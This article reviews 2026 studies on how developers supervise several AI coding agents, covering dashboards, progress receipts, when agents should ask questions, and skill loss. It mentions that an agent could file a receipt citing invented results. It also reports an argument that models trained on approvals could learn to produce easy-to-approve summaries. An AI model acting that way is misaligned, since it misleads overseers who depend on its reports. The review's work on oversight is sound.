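Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot with 16 developers, nearly all of them fairly new to running several agents. Each had 20 minutes to complete six tickets for a dating app and another 20 minutes for six tickets for a shopping app. They used GitHub Copilot's agents for both apps but had ParallelPilot for only one. The researchers varied which app came with ParallelPilot and whether participants used it first or second. Without it, participants could still run several agents, make separate copies of the code and keep notes.

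| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking agents* | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help* | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control* | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents* | 3.94 | 4.13 |

*Participants' own ratings, from 1 to 7.

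Participants completed 63% more tickets per minute with the tool and supervised about one more agent at their busiest. The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. With only 16 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small gain in control. But they reported a very large gain in noticing when agents needed them, so the tool helped more with noticing than with control.

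The gain in speed is weak evidence of quality. The researchers checked that the code contained the changes participants had reported, but participants didn't have to review the code or merge it with other work. The code for some of the extra tickets could have had silent defects like those in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

The dashboard's own contribution is also unclear, because the tool helped with planning and record-keeping too, and participants watched a short video about the five practices before using it. Eight people used the tool first and then worked without it. Six of them said they still applied what they had learned, for example by asking which tasks would change the same file. Some of the benefit may therefore come from learning to plan, which doesn't require a dashboard.

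### Knowing the status and judging the work

A yellow card shows that an agent needs an answer, but the user has to know what the agent has built so far, and why, to give a good one. A blue card can be more misleading, because an agent taking entirely the wrong approach has the same blue card as one that is doing well.

In the pipeline experiment, people could judge whether a partner was going the right way just by seeing where the partner was going. In the puzzle experiments, the helper could compare the worker's blocks with a picture of the correct answer. A developer usually has no such picture and has to inspect the code, which is already hard with one agent.

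The tool may also have given participants fewer chances to learn about the work. Without it, they had to work out what each agent was doing whenever they switched windows, and two said this refreshed their memory. One person described using ParallelPilot as "giving up my internal representation". Another was less inclined to inspect the work closely and noticed "a tendency to just keep going forward". When Long and colleagues asked which arrangement made the agents' output easier to verify, nine people saw no difference, four preferred ParallelPilot and three preferred working without it.

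Long and colleagues suggest adjusting the amount of detail to the task. A change to a database's structure deserves more of the developer's attention than a corrected typo. They also recommend making it easy to get from each summary to the code it describes, so that a developer who has lost track of the work can catch up quickly.

### Progress that needs a receipt

A user can confirm every finished task with three agents, but not with dozens of projects. *Project Progress Desk* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that gives each project a row with a percentage and a progress bar. The bar can move without the user's confirmation only if an agent supplies evidence.

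One agent drafts a checklist for the project and gives each item a share of the total. Other agents do the work, and when one finishes a task, it files a receipt that lists the result, the supporting files, any obstacle and the next step. The Desk accepts the receipt only if the item is on the current checklist and the files are inside the project and match their recorded hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. If a file changes later, the Desk keeps the last valid figure and flags the project.

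In Ye and colleagues' example, baseline runs, which new results are compared with, make up 30% of a project. An agent files a receipt for 23 of the 30 runs, up from 17.

| | Points for baseline runs | Project total |
|---|---|---|
| Before the receipt | 30 × 17/30 = 17 | 58.4% |
| After the receipt | 30 × 23/30 = 23 | 64.4% |

Receipts support 53 of the 64.4 points. The other 11.4 come from an agent's earlier estimate of work that no receipt has measured yet. The bar shows these points in a lighter shade, with the date of the estimate.

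An accepted receipt proves that an agent reported 23 runs under a checklist item, and that the files it cited exist and have not changed since. It doesn't prove that the files contain 23 runs or that the agent carried them out properly, since a file of invented results would also match its hash. But unlike a message that the runs are going well, the receipt gives the user specific files to open.

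Receipts also can't show that the checklist is right. If the baseline runs counted for 15% of the project instead of 30%, the same six runs would add three points instead of six. If the checklist left out an essential job, the bar could reach 100% before that job was done.

The baseline example uses simulated data, and the only evidence from real work is the researchers' own experience. They began using the Desk in September 2026, and about 30 members of their lab now use it. One of their hardware projects had passed all 30 component checks but stood at only 25%, because the parts still had to work together and a storage problem was blocking the quality tests. The component results alone would have looked much more encouraging. Ye and colleagues plan to compare the Desk with an ordinary project table, which would show whether it helps people find blocked projects.

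### Watching or walking away

Dashboards are most useful to people who don't intend to watch their agents continuously. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers using agents on their own projects and asked them to draw how they supervised the work. The researchers adapted their seven stages of supervision from Thomas Sheridan's account of how people supervise machines such as autopilots and industrial robots.

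| Stage | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, the limits and the test of success |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning and changes as it works |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else |
| Review | Compares the finished work with what they wanted |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct |
| Manual fix | Makes the correction themselves |
| Update assets | Records lessons in files that agents will use in later tasks |

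The developers distinguished waiting from monitoring, although Sheridan's account did not treat waiting as a separate stage. While waiting, they might plan another task, check on a different agent or watch YouTube. Many alternated between waiting and monitoring. One would read for a while, do something else, then look again and stop the agent if something seemed "really off".

Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit discussions about supervising agents. Some developers reported that a detailed plan let them leave agents alone for long periods, in one case for days. Their plans specified which files the agent could change, what it must not touch and how to tell when the task was finished. Some also had a second agent watch for agents that had got stuck.

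Others followed the work partly to understand their own program. One developer occasionally rewrote a risky piece of code by hand, "just to keep the map in my head". Someone who expects to repair the program later has more reason to do this than someone trying out an idea they may throw away.

The link between good plans and longer absences is based on developers' own accounts. People may be more likely to post about an agent that ran successfully for days than about one that wasted a weekend. Park and colleagues also didn't test whether better plans reduced mistakes.

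Choosing whether to watch an agent or do something else is awkward when it takes only a few minutes. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents every day. One said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often stayed to watch, which felt like a waste of time, and they mostly found the agent's account of its work hard to follow. Eleven sometimes switched to another task, but could stay away longer than they meant to.

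### When an agent should interrupt

Someone who walks away depends on the agent to call them back, but notifications that keep people informed can also distract them. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), Iqbal and Bailey found that holding notifications until a natural break in a person's work can reduce frustration and improve reaction time.

But the delay hurts the agent's work. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from an agent's instructions and supplied it partway through the task. Some instructions left the goal unclear, and others left out an input, such as which data to use. The table covers the benchmark where timing mattered most and shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

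| When the agent received the information | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the work, while clarifying an input remains useful until about halfway. These figures suggest a smaller difference, since by the 30% mark both kinds of clarification had lost about three-quarters of the benefit they had at the 10% mark. The samples were small, and the pattern didn't hold in a set of code repairs, where telling the agent about a missing rule still helped after 90% of the work.

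The models, which date from late 2025, asked for help too late or not at all. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 asked for help in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

An agent with other work to do can ask a question early without forcing the user to answer immediately. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a mathematical model of several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent can ask, search for the answer itself, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also withdraw its question if a search succeeds. In the model, an agent with other work to do is sometimes better off asking sooner, because it loses less time waiting. An agent that asks more questions is therefore not necessarily worse.

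Deciding which question to answer first is harder than sorting them by urgency. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, agent A has the most urgent task and a 75% chance of finding its answer in existing records. Agent B's task is less urgent, but B has only a 10% chance of finding its answer there. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first.

Suppose agent C is also waiting, with the least urgent task and no chance of finding its own answer. The person should answer B first. A will probably find its answer in the meantime, which frees the person to help C next. Answering A first would raise the total expected cost by about 4%. The calculation assumes that the software has the probability that each agent will find its own answer, which would be hard to estimate in practice.

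Designers could instead limit the number of questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. Limits of one to three questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by 36–73%, while the agents kept 86–94% of their task scores. Some of that reduction is automatic, since agents asked only 2.84 questions per session without a limit.

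The cost measure was also higher for questions that were hard to read or not worth asking. For example, asking a customer to confirm their only order wastes their time, but asking them to approve a replacement is worthwhile because only they can approve it. Having the agent check each question against the user's earlier answers reduced the cost by another 13%, with little loss in score.

These tests involved one agent at a time. With several agents, even sensible questions can arrive close together. In *Calm Agent*, Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out that grouping questions would reduce interruptions but could delay an urgent one. They suggest keeping less urgent questions unobtrusive but accessible, and using stronger signals for urgent ones. They have built a prototype but not yet tested it with users.

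### Whether agents push people out of the loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents makes people worse at it. They begin with what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, that operators get less practice as machines take over more of their work, yet need their skills most when the machine fails.

Agents send users a steady stream of plans and requests to approve, and tired users start approving them without much thought. If developers train models on these approvals, the models may learn to produce confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to approve, which would give users even less reason to look closely.

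Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility, not something they have observed. Much of their evidence that skills decline comes from users' own accounts and from research on other uses of AI, such as writing essays. Some participants in the ParallelPilot experiment made similar comments, including one who said, "I feel like I'm getting dumber". But 20 minutes with a tool is too short for a skill to decline, so the comments are better evidence that people paid less attention to the details while using it.

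Whether people lose touch with a task they hand to an agent depends on the tool's design. Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a side chat next to the agent's window that lists decisions the agent has made without asking, along with ideas to explore. Users can discuss these without affecting the agent's work. Sixteen people tried tasks with and without Sidecar. With it, they spent less time away from the task and felt more involved, even though the agent was still doing the work. It also helped them notice choices that their instructions had left open.

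Sidecar also increased people's mental workload, partly because they had to work out how its suggestions related to the main task. Users in a hurry might ignore it. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools would help, but argue that no display can make up for hours of approvals or an employer who rewards only output. They recommend breaks, rotating the job between people and regular practice without AI.

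The reply is convincing for a single session, but neither experiment followed people long enough to see whether their skills declined. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing for this by planting known errors in an agent's work and recording whether the person overseeing it catches them. A run of missed errors could prompt a break or retraining. They acknowledge that this would also be workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results in performance reviews.
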